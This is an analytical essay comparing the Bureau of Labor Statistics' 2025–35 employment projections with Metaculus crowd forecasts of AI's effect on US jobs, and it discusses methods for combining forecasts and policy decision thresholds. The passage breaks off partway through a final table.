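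Machovec and colleagues observe that new technologies usually take longer to displace workers than technologists expect, and the cases of the truck drivers and the 47% estimate both support this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still defends its assumption about technology by citing slow adoption, but it now adds that AI may make future progress faster than in the past.

The case of photographic process workers is the main reason not to rely on such delays. Consumer digital cameras had been on sale since the 1990s, yet in 2004 employment in photo processing had never been higher. Two-thirds of the jobs then disappeared in ten years, because people with digital cameras had no film to develop and lower prices could not bring them back. Four years without large job losses from language models is therefore weak evidence about 2035. Employers have been slow to replace workers so far, but a ten-year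 projection has to allow for the possibility that they will catch up.

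## How far apart are the two on AI and jobs, and why?

BLS and Metaculus forecasters are 6 to 8 percentage points apart on total employment in 2035. Their answers suggest that expected improvements in AI explain only part of this gap, because the forecasters would still expect fewer jobs than BLS projects if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

BLS projects that employment will grow 3.5%, from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. This is only slightly more optimistic than its projection a year earlier, of 3.1% growth from 2024 to 2034, ending at 175.2 million. Extending that projection to 2035 at the same pace, about half a million jobs a year, gives 175.7 million, roughly 500,000 fewer than BLS now projects. In the earlier round, BLS expected four sectors to shrink, with most of the losses in retail (*Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34*,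 2026). It now names only retail and the federal government as shrinking, and expects retail to lose just 27,500 jobs.

The Metaculus figure is harder to determine. When the Hub opened in April 2026, forecasters expected employment to fall by about 3% by 2035. In December, Metaculus displayed a "median overall employment forecast" of +1% for 2027, −0.5% for 2030 and −4% for 2035. But those numbers appear directly above one forecaster's explanation of "my 2027 estimate", so they may be that person's own medians rather than the crowd's. On 5 December, the Metaculus (2026) dashboard of combined forecasts gave a median of −2.2% for 2035, from 61 forecasters. Six months earlier, Metaculus (2026) had reported −2.0%, from 37 forecasters.

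The dashboard figures are the better ones to compare with BLS because they certainly describe the whole crowd. With them, the gap is 5.7 points (nearly 10 million jobs) instead of 7.5 points. Either gap is about the size of an ordinary BLS error, since the agency's projections for 2004–14 and 2014–24 missed by 9.6 and 6.4 points.

The median also understates the crowd's pessimism. The lower half of the distribution is more spread out than the upper half, because forecasters can imagine very large job losses more easily than very large gains. If each half is roughly shaped like a bell curve, the mean is about −3.6%. This is lower than the median, and it gives the expected number of jobs rather than the middle outcome.

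### Little to tell them apart before 2030

BLS publishes a projection only for the final year, so any BLS figure for 2027 or 2030 is an interpolation. If employment grew at a constant rate, the increase after t years would be

1.035^(t/10) − 1

That gives 0.7% by 2027 and 1.7% by 2030. The last column of the table shows how likely Metaculus forecasters think it is that employment will be at least as high as the BLS figure, assuming their probability is spread evenly between the published quartiles.

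| Year | BLS | Metaculus median | Middle half of Metaculus distribution | Chance of at least the BLS figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | +0.7% (interpolated) | 0.0% | −2.3% to +1.8% | 40% |
| 2030 | +1.7% (interpolated) | −0.9% | −6.2% to +3.2% | 34% |
| 2035 | +3.5% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% | 29% |

By 2030 the two paths are 2.7 points apart, or about 4.6 million jobs. At the pace of the past decade, the economy would add that many jobs in less than three years. A moderate recession could produce a gap of that size even if AI had no effect on jobs, and a few years of strong growth could mask an AI effect just as large.

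If employment is 1.7% higher in 2030, that will be weak evidence against the Metaculus forecast, because its forecasters already give a result that good a one-in-three chance. They also expect most of the job losses to come later. One of them, quoted on the Hub, thinks that new companies built around AI will take several years to displace the old ones.

Long-term unemployment might show sooner which of the two is more accurate. It was about 1% of the labor force when the Hub opened, and the median forecast is 2.8% for 2030 and 3.9% for 2035. The BLS projection doesn't allow for an increase that large.

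### Software developers

Software developers are the clearest case of disagreement about a single occupation. BLS projects 10% growth, from 1,717,800 jobs in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035, in *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a page of its career guide. Metaculus forecasters expect a fall of 10.4%, which would leave about 1.54 million jobs, about 350,000 fewer than BLS projects.

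BLS's projections have been moving closer to the crowd's forecasts. BLS projected 17.9% growth in developer jobs for 2023–33. Its next projection, for 2024–34, was 16%, according to *National Employment Trends* on O*NET OnLine, a government-sponsored site that republishes BLS figures. That projection put the number of developers at 1,961,400 in 2034. The latest projection ends a year later and has 68,800 fewer developers.

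The agency still expects strong demand for software, including software for robots, connected devices and network security. On Metaculus' *Software Developers* page, the Pro Forecaster Nathan Metzger calls the occupation "#1 on the chopping block", partly because he sees almost no chance of legal protection for developers. Another Pro Forecaster, Adonis da Silva, finds it plausible that AI will be excellent at writing software within two years, but doubts this would completely eliminate the role.

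These views have more in common than the two percentages suggest, because both could imply a boom in demand for software. If AI doubles what each developer can produce by 2035, customers would have to buy 120% more software than in 2025 to match the BLS projection, and 79% more to match the Metaculus forecast.

Metaculus forecasters have come to think a large increase in developer jobs is much less likely. In June, they together gave a one-in-four chance to growth above 25%, but by December they gave the same chance to growth above only 5%. The number of forecasters rose from 42 to 61 in that time, so it isn't clear how much of the shift came from people changing their minds and how much from newcomers being more pessimistic.

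If growth is constant, the BLS projection implies a 5.0% rise in developer employment by 2030, while the Metaculus median is a 6.7% fall. The Metaculus forecasters see about a one-in-four chance of a result at least as high as the BLS figure. Developer employment will therefore be a slightly better early test of the two forecasts than total employment, but it won't be decisive.

The crowd expects some occupations to grow. It forecasts 11.8% more registered nurses by 2035, while BLS projects 8.0% growth for the wider group of healthcare practitioners and technicians. The crowd also expects 4.9% more engineers and 3.9% more physicians.

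### AI in the BLS numbers

BLS says its projections take AI into account, whereas Metaculus treats the BLS total as a baseline for a world with no AI or limited AI. The agency's analysts considered language models, image and video generators, and AI agents, and BLS reports that most of the resulting changes were in computing, the arts and media, business administration and law.

Some of the changes add jobs. BLS projects that the industry that includes data centers will grow by 25.1%, or 120,400 jobs. It projects that utilities will be the fastest-growing sector, because data centers need so much electricity. It also expects demand for AI systems and research to help create 926,700 jobs in professional, scientific and technical services.

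The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects a loss of 752,100 office and administrative jobs, or 4.0%, partly because of AI and other automation tools. It also expects AI to contribute to a 1.4% decline in sales jobs. In slides on generative AI, BLS said it expected the technology to reduce employment in several office occupations and have a mixed effect on computer jobs.

These adjustments hardly affect total employment, though, because the total follows from the size of the labor force. The 3.5% is more accurately called a full-employment baseline than a no-AI baseline.

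### The new exposure categories

With the 2025–35 projections, BLS released a table that rates each occupation's AI exposure, a measure of how far AI can do or assist the occupation's tasks. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains how the agency sorted 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

It combined five outside sources. Three are theoretical. In two of these, people or language models judged whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes, and in the third, survey respondents judged whether particular AI applications were related to the abilities a job requires. The other two use records of what people ask AI to do. Anthropic matched conversations with its Claude models to occupational tasks, and Microsoft did something similar with its Copilot assistant.

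BLS converts every score into a percentile rank, the percentage of occupations with a lower score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that paralegals ranked above 90%, 80% and 60% of occupations in the theoretical sources, and above 70% and 50% in the two based on use. BLS would take the median of each set, 80% and 60%. An algorithm would then group paralegals with occupations that had similar pairs of medians. Some sources didn't cover every occupation, so BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks.

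A rank shows only how an occupation compares with others. If AI became twice as good at every task, the ranks and categories would stay the same. The theoretical sources also describe AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, which seriously limits their usefulness to anyone planning a career in 2026.

BLS cautions that the categories are not forecasts of employment, wages or productivity, and that they don't estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers with it. They also don't distinguish between AI that takes over a task and AI that helps someone do it. All five sources treat a job as a bundle of separate tasks, so they ignore bottlenecks. If AI can do nine of the ten steps in a job but the last one needs a person who understands the other nine, the employer may still need that person.

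Metaculus forecasters consider some of these things and sometimes reach different conclusions from the exposure research. Teachers have high exposure in that research, but the forecasters expect only 3.3% fewer of them by 2035, because they think parents and schools will want people in classrooms. They expect the number of laborers and movers to fall more, by 6.5%. Warehouse work has low exposure to language models, but robots may learn to do it.

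### Dividing up the gap

Metaculus also asks how employment would change if AI stagnated at roughly its 2026 capabilities. In December, the median forecast for 2035 was +0.7%. We can use this forecast to roughly separate the part of the gap that comes from expected AI progress from the rest.

| | Employment in 2035 compared with 2025 | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| BLS projection | +3.5% | |
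| Metaculus, if AI stagnates | +0.7% | −2.8 points |
| Metaculus, all outcomes | −2.2% | −2.9 points |

About half of the gap disappears in the forecast for a world where AI stagnates, which is 2.9 points higher than the main forecast. Those 2.9 points are a low estimate of the effect the forecasters expect AI to have on employment, because the main forecast already includes some chance that AI will stagnate. If that chance were 20%, and if medians could be averaged like means, the forecast for a world where AI keeps improving would be about −3.0%, or 3.7 points below the stagnation forecast.

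The other reason is that AI would still be in use under stagnation. Existing models would keep getting cheaper, and more employers would learn to use them. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be*, the page for the stagnation question, lists both among the factors that would reduce employment. It also lists a fall in the value of technology companies. Stagnation could cause such a fall by disappointing investors, and jobs could be lost as a result.

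So the total effect of AI in the crowd's forecast is probably more than 2.9 points. It would reach 5.7 points only if the forecasters agreed with BLS about everything else, and they don't seem to. The estimate is rough. Only 48 people answered the stagnation question in December, compared with 61 for the main one, and the same calculation in June gave 1.9 points. Metaculus plans to publish a comparison that uses the same forecasters for both questions, which should be more reliable.

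Recessions, which BLS leaves out, account for some of the rest. If GDP is growing, the Metaculus median is −1.2%, about 1 point higher than the unconditional forecast. That difference can't simply be subtracted from the 2.8 because it overlaps with the effect of AI: mass layoffs or a crash in AI shares could cause a downturn.

Demographic assumptions may also explain some of the gap. Metaculus's page for the main employment question lists falling birth rates among the factors that limit job growth. But children born in 2026 will still be too young to work in 2035, and BLS already uses population projections that include the smaller cohorts born after 2007. A forecaster who lowers the BLS figure to account for low birth rates is probably counting their effect twice.

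Immigration is a better reason for disagreement because it can change the workforce quickly. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) notes that other reports had attributed slower job growth to a sharp drop in immigration. Forecasters on the stagnation question consider a large influx of immigrants unlikely. If the Census Bureau's population projections assume too many new arrivals, the BLS total is too high for reasons unrelated to AI.

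### Full employment

The deepest disagreement is about what happens when each worker can produce more. Metaculus forecasters expect labor productivity to be 27.5% higher in 2035 than in 2025, or about 2.5% a year. They also expect a shorter working week, of 36.5 hours, which Metaculus describes as a reduction of about two hours. Together with employment, these forecasts imply a figure for output:

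output = employment × weekly hours × output per hour
≈ 0.978 × 0.948 × 1.275 ≈ 1.18

Together, the medians imply that output would grow by about 18% in ten years, or 1.7% a year. This figure is only approximate, because the medians come from different questions answered by different people. But it suggests that the crowd expects AI to produce fairly normal growth with less work.

If productivity grew by the same amount but employment rose by 3.5% and hours per worker stayed the same, as the BLS assumes, output would grow by 32%, or 2.8% a year. The forecasters in effect expect that people wouldn't buy that much, or would take some of the gains as free time.

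Their forecast for long-term unemployment fits this picture. If it rose from 1% to 3.9% of the labor force, about 3% of workers who would otherwise have had jobs would be without them. That alone would account for roughly half of the 5.7-point gap, and the forecast for new graduates is worse, with unemployment of 10.5% in 2035. (This is another way of dividing the same gap, so the half due to unemployment and the half due to AI progress overlap.)

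The assumption of full employment is defensible. Productivity has risen for two centuries without leaving most people out of work, and an agency that projected mass unemployment would need to explain why this time was different. One forecaster on the Hub tries to explain this. They expect new jobs and cheaper products to protect employment until 2030, but think AI will have improved so much by 2035 that its effect on jobs will outweigh both. They say they are very uncertain and that a political backlash could slow AI down.

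### What counts as a job

BLS and Metaculus may not be counting the same thing. The BLS projections start from a survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed, workers in private households and most of agriculture. BLS adds these groups from a survey of households to estimate all jobs.

Metaculus will use Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), an annual BLS survey of employers that omits the self-employed, to settle its questions about occupations. The Hub doesn't list a source for total employment, and a count of jobs on company payrolls could give a different answer from a count of everyone at work.

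The difference in coverage would matter if AI changed the share of workers who are self-employed. Suppose that share is 6% now and rises to 8% by 2035 because AI makes it easier to run a one-person business. A survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed, would show employment falling by 2.1% even if the total number of workers hadn't changed. The effect could be larger for software developers, who can easily freelance. If the self-employed share stays the same, the difference in coverage will have almost no effect on percentage changes.

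Forecasters have also raised the opposite problem, that official employment could fall less than the amount of work people do. One suggests that by 2035 BLS may be counting as work some activities that look more like leisure to us. Others mention "dark leisure", where employees use AI to finish early and don't tell their employer.

### Who is forecasting

Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and a tournament about AI and jobs presumably attracts people who already think AI is important. They have limited financial incentive to be accurate about 2035. The tournament offers $20,000 in prizes for its longest-range questions, payable in 2036, and another $5,000 for well-argued comments, whether or not they prove right.

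The forecasters also disagree a lot with one another. When the Hub opened, Ľuboš Saloky, one of the Pro Forecasters, expected a fall of roughly 11%. The dashboard measures how far the average forecaster's distribution lies from the combined one, and for employment in 2035 this distance is 11% of the question's range, twice the site's typical figure. The range is about 60 points wide, so the average distance is around 6.6 points if both of the dashboard's measures use that scale. The typical forecaster would then be further from the crowd than the crowd is from BLS, and a different 61 people could easily have produced a different median.

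*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger and colleagues, 2026) is a useful check because it recruited particular groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with very accurate records, and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual GDP growth of 2.5%. Each group also expected a small decline in labor force participation, consistent with an aging population.

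This agreement makes it less likely that Metaculus's forecasters are pessimistic merely because they expect AI to improve quickly. Economists also expect substantial progress, but they don't seem to expect it to eliminate many jobs soon. According to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, the median economist in the study expected participation to fall by 1.6% over five years, from 61.9% of working-age people. That would take it to 60.9%, or to 60.3% if the figure means percentage points.

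The number of jobs can rise while the participation rate falls, because the population is growing. If the population grows by 0.5% a year and unemployment stays the same, the economists' forecast implies a change in employment of between −0.1% and +0.9% by 2030. That range lies between the Metaculus median of −0.9% and the interpolated BLS figure of +1.7%.

### AI progress or its economic effects?

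Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen under "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses human performance at many mental and physical tasks. Futurism reports that economists would expect participation of 59.3% in 2030 in that case. Participation hasn't been below 60% in more than five decades, but this forecast is only 1 to 1.6 points below what the same economists expect without assuming rapid progress.

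That small difference limits how much of their disagreement about jobs can come from different views of AI progress. Suppose two economists agree that rapid progress would lower participation by 2 points by 2030, compared with slower progress. One thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance and the other 50%. This explains a gap of 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 points, between their forecasts. If their forecasts are 3 points apart, most of the disagreement must be about something else, such as how quickly employers will adopt AI or how many new jobs it will create.

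In forecasts for 2030, economists probably disagree more about AI's economic effects than about its progress. Progress could matter more by 2035, because employers will have had longer to act on it. On Metaculus, the stagnation forecast differs from the main forecast by 1.8 points for 2030 and 2.9 points for 2035.

This also means faster progress in AI won't necessarily bring the forecasts closer together. An economist who expects customers to buy more of whatever AI makes cheaper has no reason to forecast fewer jobs, even if a new model passes every test.

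### Economic growth

Official bodies also disagree about AI and growth. CBO's projection includes about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year from generative AI, which makes output 1% higher by 2036 than it would otherwise be. The Administration projects growth of about 3% a year. Karger and colleagues put the typical forecast from agencies and private forecasters at 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

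| Annual growth | Increase in output over ten years |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (typical long-run baseline) | 18% |
| 2.0% (typical medium-run baseline) | 22% |
| 2.5% (median of all five groups) | 28% |
| 3.0% (Administration) | 34% |

The five groups' forecast is half a point above the medium-run baseline, a gap five times as large as CBO's allowance for AI. Some of that gap may reflect differences unrelated to AI, such as different views about immigration or government policy. The Administration's figure is even harder to read as a forecast about AI, because it probably also includes the hoped-for effects of the president's policies.

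CBO's allowance for AI, a 1% gain in productivity, is too small to cause job losses as large as Metaculus forecasters expect. Even if nobody bought the additional output, that gain would replace only about 1% of the country's work, whereas the forecasters attribute a loss of at least 2.9% of employment to AI.

However, the Administration could be right about faster growth whether BLS or Metaculus is right about jobs. If the economy grew by 3% a year and employment rose by 3.5% over the decade, as BLS projects, output per job would have to increase by 30%, or 2.6% a year. If employment fell by 2.2% instead, as Metaculus forecasts, output per job would have to increase by 37%, or 3.2% a year.

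## Can the two be combined into one forecast?

It makes more sense to treat the BLS projection as one possible future and ask how likely it is than to average it with the Metaculus forecast. Combining two forecasts of the same quantity usually improves accuracy, and economists have had a formula for doing it since 1969. But BLS projects employment under stated assumptions, while Metaculus forecasters consider every outcome, so an average of their numbers is hard to interpret.

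### Choosing the weights

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to average two forecasts so that the result has the smallest expected squared error. One of their examples, which *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces, combined two models' predictions of the miles that airline passengers flew in 1953. If both forecasts are right on average, the best weight on the first is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

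Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two forecasts' errors, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. The second forecast gets the remaining weight, 1 − w.

The Economics Network, which supports economics teaching at British universities, gives an example of combining two forecasts with error variances of 2 and 12. The best weights are 0.75 for the more accurate forecast and 0.25 for the other, which give a combined error variance of 0.77. The variance is so low because the errors have a correlation of about −0.6, so when one forecast is too high, the other is usually too low. If the errors were uncorrelated, the best weights would be 0.86 and 0.14, and the variance would be 1.7. At a correlation of 0.41, the less accurate forecast would get no weight.

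Real forecasts rarely offset each other so neatly. In *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues point out that forecasters usually rely on overlapping information and similar methods. They also report that a simple average is hard to beat, even though the best weights should do better in theory. In M4, a large forecasting competition, a simple average came third on yearly data.

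This is because nobody knows the true variances and correlation. Forecasters have to estimate them from past errors, and small mistakes can change the weights a lot. For example, the typical errors in five-year growth forecasts are 1.1 points for CBO and 1.0 for the Blue Chip average. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the formula gives Blue Chip a weight of 73%. If it is 0.95, the weight is 138%, with −38% for CBO. CBO's record covers fewer than nine separate five-year periods, too few to tell those two correlations apart reliably. In either case, the best weights would reduce the typical error by less than 0.05 points compared with a simple average.

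*Corrected Forecast Combinations* also finds that supposedly optimal weights perform poorly on new data. The paper makes them competitive again by correcting for serial dependence (the tendency of errors to persist), but this correction requires a series of past errors to learn from.

### Why the formula fits badly here

Metaculus has no such series for ten-year employment forecasts. BLS has two evaluated decades, with a root mean square error of 8.2 points. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the formula gives the crowd 65% of the weight when its typical error is 6 points, and the combined forecast is a fall of 0.2%. When its typical error is 12 points, the crowd gets 32% of the weight, and the combined forecast is a rise of 1.7%. Nobody can say which is closer to the truth, and the errors are probably correlated because BLS and the crowd use the same official data.

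The forecast that is more accurate over a short period may be less accurate over a longer one. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) compares the SPF's inflation forecasts with those of a statistical model. The SPF did better for the current quarter, but the model did better one year ahead. If the ranking can reverse within a year, weights based on accuracy in forecasting next month's unemployment are a poor guide to combining forecasts for 2035.

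A simple average of the two, about +0.65%, still has some merit. Wang and colleagues note that combining forecasts that adapt at different speeds can reduce the damage from structural breaks. BLS adapts slowly and Metaculus quickly, so their forecasts seem well suited to being combined.

The more serious problem is that the BLS figure is conditional. Suppose a car's display projects a range of 300 miles if there is no detour, and a passenger who has taken that figure into account forecasts 270 because there is a one-in-three chance of a mountain detour. Averaging the two gives 285 miles, which cuts the implied chance of a detour to one in six without any new information about the route.

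### The baseline as one branch

The passenger combined the numbers correctly, by treating the display's figure as what would happen on one of two routes. The same can be done with employment. Suppose it rises by 3.5% without faster AI and falls by 11% with it. If p is the probability of faster AI, then

mean change = (1 − p) × 3.5% + p × (−11%)

A probability of 50% gives −3.75%, and 25% gives about −0.1%. Each additional 10 percentage points of probability lowers the mean by 1.45 points.

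The probabilities are illustrative. The −11% is based on Pro Forecaster Ľuboš Saloky's figure, which Metaculus says accounts for discouraged workers who leave the labor force. His forecast covers all scenarios, so his figure for a world with faster AI would presumably be lower.

This approach makes it easier to see where forecasters disagree. One forecaster could reach a mean of −2.2% by accepting both branches and giving faster AI a 39% chance. Another could reach the same mean by giving faster AI only a 25% chance but expecting growth of 0.7% without it, as Metaculus forecasters do if AI stagnates. New evidence about AI progress should change the first person's forecast more, because that person expects a larger difference between the branches.

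The mean, however, describes neither branch. On the 2025 base of 170.3 million jobs, the two branches lead to about 176 million and 152 million, while a mean of −3.75% implies 164 million. If each branch has a 50% probability and outcomes within each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance of ending up within 2 points of −3.75% is only about 4%, so 164 million jobs is a poor basis for planning.

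The mean can also be far from the median, which is the number Metaculus publishes. The table uses the same assumption about the spread within each branch.

| Probability of faster AI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.1% | +2.2% |
| 40% | −2.3% | +0.6% |
| 50% | −3.75% | −3.75% |
| 60% | −5.2% | −8.1% |

The mean changes steadily, while the median drops sharply once the second branch becomes the more likely one. A reader who works out the probability of faster AI from the crowd's median of −2.2% should get 49%, but would get 39% by mistaking the median for a mean.

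### More than two branches

Researchers have already collected forecasts in this form. On average, the economists in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave slow AI progress by 2030 a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Their median forecast for labor force participation in 2030 was 61.5% if progress is slow, 59.3% if it is rapid and 61.0% overall. If we treat these medians as means, raising the probability of rapid progress to 50% lowers the overall forecast only to about 60.3%.

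The researchers also checked whether each person's scenario forecasts were consistent with their overall forecast, and asked them to reconsider if not. A platform that collects conditional forecasts from different groups of people can't make this check.

The choice of scenarios matters as much as the probabilities assigned to them. In *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025) studied the scenarios that Federal Reserve staff prepared in December 2007. The baseline was growth of 1.3% in 2008, and the alternatives ranged from a fall of 0.4% in a credit crunch to growth of 1.9% with strong exports. The researchers searched for the weights that would bring a mixture of these scenarios as close as possible to a separate statistical forecast of the risks. They also added an artificial scenario with a very wide range to represent possibilities the staff had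 left out.

Even the best mixture was 28–29% "incomplete" by their measure, mainly because no scenario was bad enough. The figure was only about 9% for the scenarios from December 2018, a calmer time. The two-branch example for 2035 is also incomplete, since it leaves out an ordinary recession, a change in immigration, and the possibility that faster AI creates more jobs than it eliminates.

### Entropic tilting

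Entropic tilting is a way to bring an outside forecast into a model without rebuilding the model. The forecaster runs the model many times and gives every simulated outcome the same weight. They then change the weights until the average matches the outside forecast, while keeping the new weights as close as possible to the old ones. Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman (2002), in *Forecasting Using Relative Entropy*, measure the distance between the two sets of weights by

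K = Σ new weight × log(new weight / old weight)

The smallest distance always comes from weights of the form

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(γy)

where y is the simulated outcome and γ is whatever number makes the average come out right. The table shows a hypothetical model with five simulations. Its average forecast is no change in employment, and an outside forecaster expects a fall of 3%.

| Simulated change in employment | Unemployment in that simulation | Original weight | New weight |
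|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 9% | 20% | 34% |
| −5% | 7% | 20% | 25% |
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 18% |
| +5% | 4% | 20% | 13% |
| +10% | 4% | 20% | 10% |

With the new weights, average employment falls by 3%. The simulations with large job losses also have high unemployment, so average unemployment rises from 5.8% to 6.6%, even though the outside forecaster never mentioned unemployment. The method's main attraction is that one outside number can update everything else in the model.

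Robertson and colleagues took a model that the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta used in the 1990s and made its interest-rate forecasts for the next six months match prices in the futures market. The typical error for interest rates fell by about 60% one quarter ahead, but by only 5% eight quarters ahead. The effect on other variables was mixed. Four quarters ahead, errors were 10% smaller for unemployment and 11% larger for inflation.

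*Using Entropic Tilting to Combine BVAR Forecasts with External Nowcasts* (Krueger, Clark and Ravazzolo, 2014) combines a model's forecasts with the SPF's forecasts for the current quarter. In the last quarter of 2008, the SPF expected GDP to shrink at an annual rate of 2.9%, a decline the model had been slower to detect. GDP actually shrank at a rate of 6.55%, so tilting moved the model's forecast in the right direction but not far enough. The table shows how tilting changed the model's typical error over the period from 1988 to 2013.

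| Forecast for | GDP growth | Unemployment | Interest rate on 3-month Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | −34% | −36% | −67% |
| 1 quarter later | −5% | −24% | −29% |
| 2 quarters later | −5% | −18% | −17% |
| 3 quarters later | +1% | −13% | −12% |
| 4 quarters later | +1% | −10% | −8% |

The gains lasted longest for unemployment and interest rates, which change slowly, so this quarter's level helps predict next year's. However, the improvements for unemployment weren't statistically significant beyond the current quarter in this version of the test. In *Combining Survey Long-Run Forecasts and Nowcasts with BVAR Forecasts Using Relative Entropy*, Tallman and Zaman (2018) extended the method to surveys' long-run forecasts, which are closer to what a ten-year projection would need.

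Tilting can also make a forecast much worse. When Robertson and colleagues forced a model's forecasts to fit a standard theory of consumption and interest rates, its errors eight quarters ahead roughly doubled. The new weights were so uneven that the simulations were worth only about 5% of their original number, which was a warning sign. But uneven weights show only that the model and the outside source differ. In September 1994, matching the futures market left half of the simulations with less than 10% of the total weight, and the market was more accurate than the model then.

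BLS publishes a single figure, so tilting its projection toward the crowd's forecast would first require turning that figure into a range of simulated outcomes. One option is to draw them from a normal distribution centered on +3.5%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points based on BLS's past errors. Employment would then fall by more than 11.3% in about 4% of the simulations, but the Metaculus crowd gives that outcome a 25% chance. To match the crowd, each of those simulations would have to count about seven times as much as before.

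Reweighting can't produce an outcome that the model never simulates. If every simulation ended in full employment, as BLS assumes, no set of weights could represent a future in which millions of people want work and can't find it.

### Passing a crowd total through the official tables

Metaculus forecasts total employment and a selection of occupations, while BLS covers about 800 occupations. A forecaster could combine the crowd's total with the BLS tables to fill in the occupations Metaculus doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues call this kind of adjustment forecast reconciliation, which means making forecasts at different levels of detail add up.

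The simplest version multiplies every BLS figure by the same factor. If employment falls 2.2% instead of rising 3.5%, there will be 5.5% fewer jobs in 2035 than the BLS projects, so this version lowers the figure for every occupation by 5.5%.

| Change in employment, 2025–35 | BLS | BLS scaled to the crowd's total | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | +3.5% | −2.2% | −2.2% |
| Software developers | +10% | +4% | −10.4% |
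| Office and administrative jobs | −4% | −9% | |

The scaled figures add up, but they still show developer employment growing, which contradicts the crowd's forecast. Scaling changes the total number of jobs but not the mix of occupations. Atalay's adjustment with an automation index changed the relative growth of occupations and left the total the same.

A better version would spread the change unevenly. *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) covers several ways to impose a known total on forecasts, including entropic tilting, and *Bayesian Benchmarking Small Area Estimation via Entropic Tilting* (2024) uses tilting to make estimates for many small areas match a benchmark. When the forecasts follow a normal distribution, tilting changes each one in proportion to its covariance with the total, so the most uncertain ones move furthest. Suppose the forecast for one group of occupations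 has a typical error of 1 million jobs, the forecast for another has a typical error of 3 million, and the errors are unrelated. If the total has to fall by 10 million, the first forecast falls by 1 million and the second by 9 million.

The most informative combined forecast would come from rerunning the BLS procedure with different assumptions. In the hypothetical economy of clinics and insurers, total employment fell from 1,000 to 960 when insurers needed 20% less labor for the same output, leaving 616 nurses and 344 clerks. Cutting every occupation by 4% would instead have left 595 nurses and 365 clerks. Both results match a crowd forecast of 960 total jobs, but only the rerun reflects where the technology is used.

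Combining the forecasts this way would restore a consistency that separate crowd forecasts lack. Occupations would add up to industries and industries to the economy, and each industry would have enough workers to produce what its customers buy. The analyst would also have to decide what happens to the people without jobs, because the crowd's total alone doesn't determine whether they keep looking for work. If they all did, the unemployment rate would rise from 4% to about 9%. If they all left the labor force, the rate would stay at 4%, but fewer people would be earning and spending.

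### Double counting, false precision and the loss of a clean baseline

Crowds start from official data, so combining the two can count the same information twice. Suppose Metaculus forecasters reach −2.2% by giving equal weight to the BLS projection of +3.5% and their own view of −7.9%. Averaging their forecast with the BLS projection again gives +0.65% and reduces the weight on their own view from a half to a quarter. If the crowd has already made good use of the official number, that number should get no additional weight. Similarly, in the economic derivatives market, the economists' survey added nothing to the traders' forecasts.

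Splitting the forecast into branches reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The −2.2% can't be the forecast for the branch with faster AI, because it already includes the chance that AI stagnates. The BLS projection also includes some effects of AI, so it isn't purely a forecast for a world without AI. Asking the same people for the probability of each branch and a forecast within it would avoid most of the double counting. Metaculus already asks what employment would be if AI stagnates, but it would also need to ask how likely that is and what employment would be otherwise.

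False precision is harder to avoid, because a table with 800 occupations would look detailed even though most of its rows would come from one uncertain total and assumptions about how to divide it. That total could also change quickly, as the crowd's forecast of the working week did. When the Hub opened in April, forecasters expected the week to shrink from 38 hours to 34 by 2035, but by December they expected a drop of only about two hours. Repeating the calculation with the crowd's quartiles, −11.3% and +4.5%, would at least show readers how much the results depend on the total.

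The case against combining the two is strongest for the official baseline. Outsiders can often trace a BLS error to a particular assumption. If BLS mixed in a crowd forecast, they would also have to work out why 61 people changed their minds. Giving the crowd forecast an official role would also give interest groups a reason to join Metaculus and try to move its median. The two sources could also repeat each other, because forecasters might start from a BLS projection that already contained their previous forecast.

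Someone outside BLS could still publish a combined forecast next to an unchanged baseline. The branch version is the easiest to check because it shows the BLS projection, the probability of faster AI and the assumed effect on jobs separately, and readers can replace any of these numbers with their own.

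## What should policymakers do while the two disagree?

Policymakers can often make a sensible decision without knowing whether BLS or Metaculus is right. They need to know how likely a bad outcome is, how much it would cost to prepare for it, and how much harm it would do if they were unprepared. Policymakers with different forecasts of employment in 2035 may still support the same program. They may also disagree about it when their central forecasts match, if some see a wider range of outcomes than others.

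### When the disagreement changes a decision

Suppose a program costs $5 billion and would avert $40 billion in losses if AI put millions of people out of work. If that never happens, the program does nothing useful. It is worth having if

probability of mass job loss × 40 > 5

so the probability has to be above 12.5%. Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same answer. An unnecessary program wastes 5, while a missing one costs a net 35, and 5/(5 + 35) is 12.5%. If the program could avert only half of the losses, the threshold would double to 25%.

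This calculation uses the probability of a severe loss, not the median forecast. Suppose the program is meant for a fall in employment of more than 11.3% by 2035. Metaculus forecasters give that a 25% chance, while the distribution based on BLS's past errors implies about 4%.

| Cost of program | Loss averted | Threshold | If the chance is 4% | If the chance is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.5% | Worth having | Worth having |
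| 5 | 40 | 12.5% | Not worth having | Worth having |
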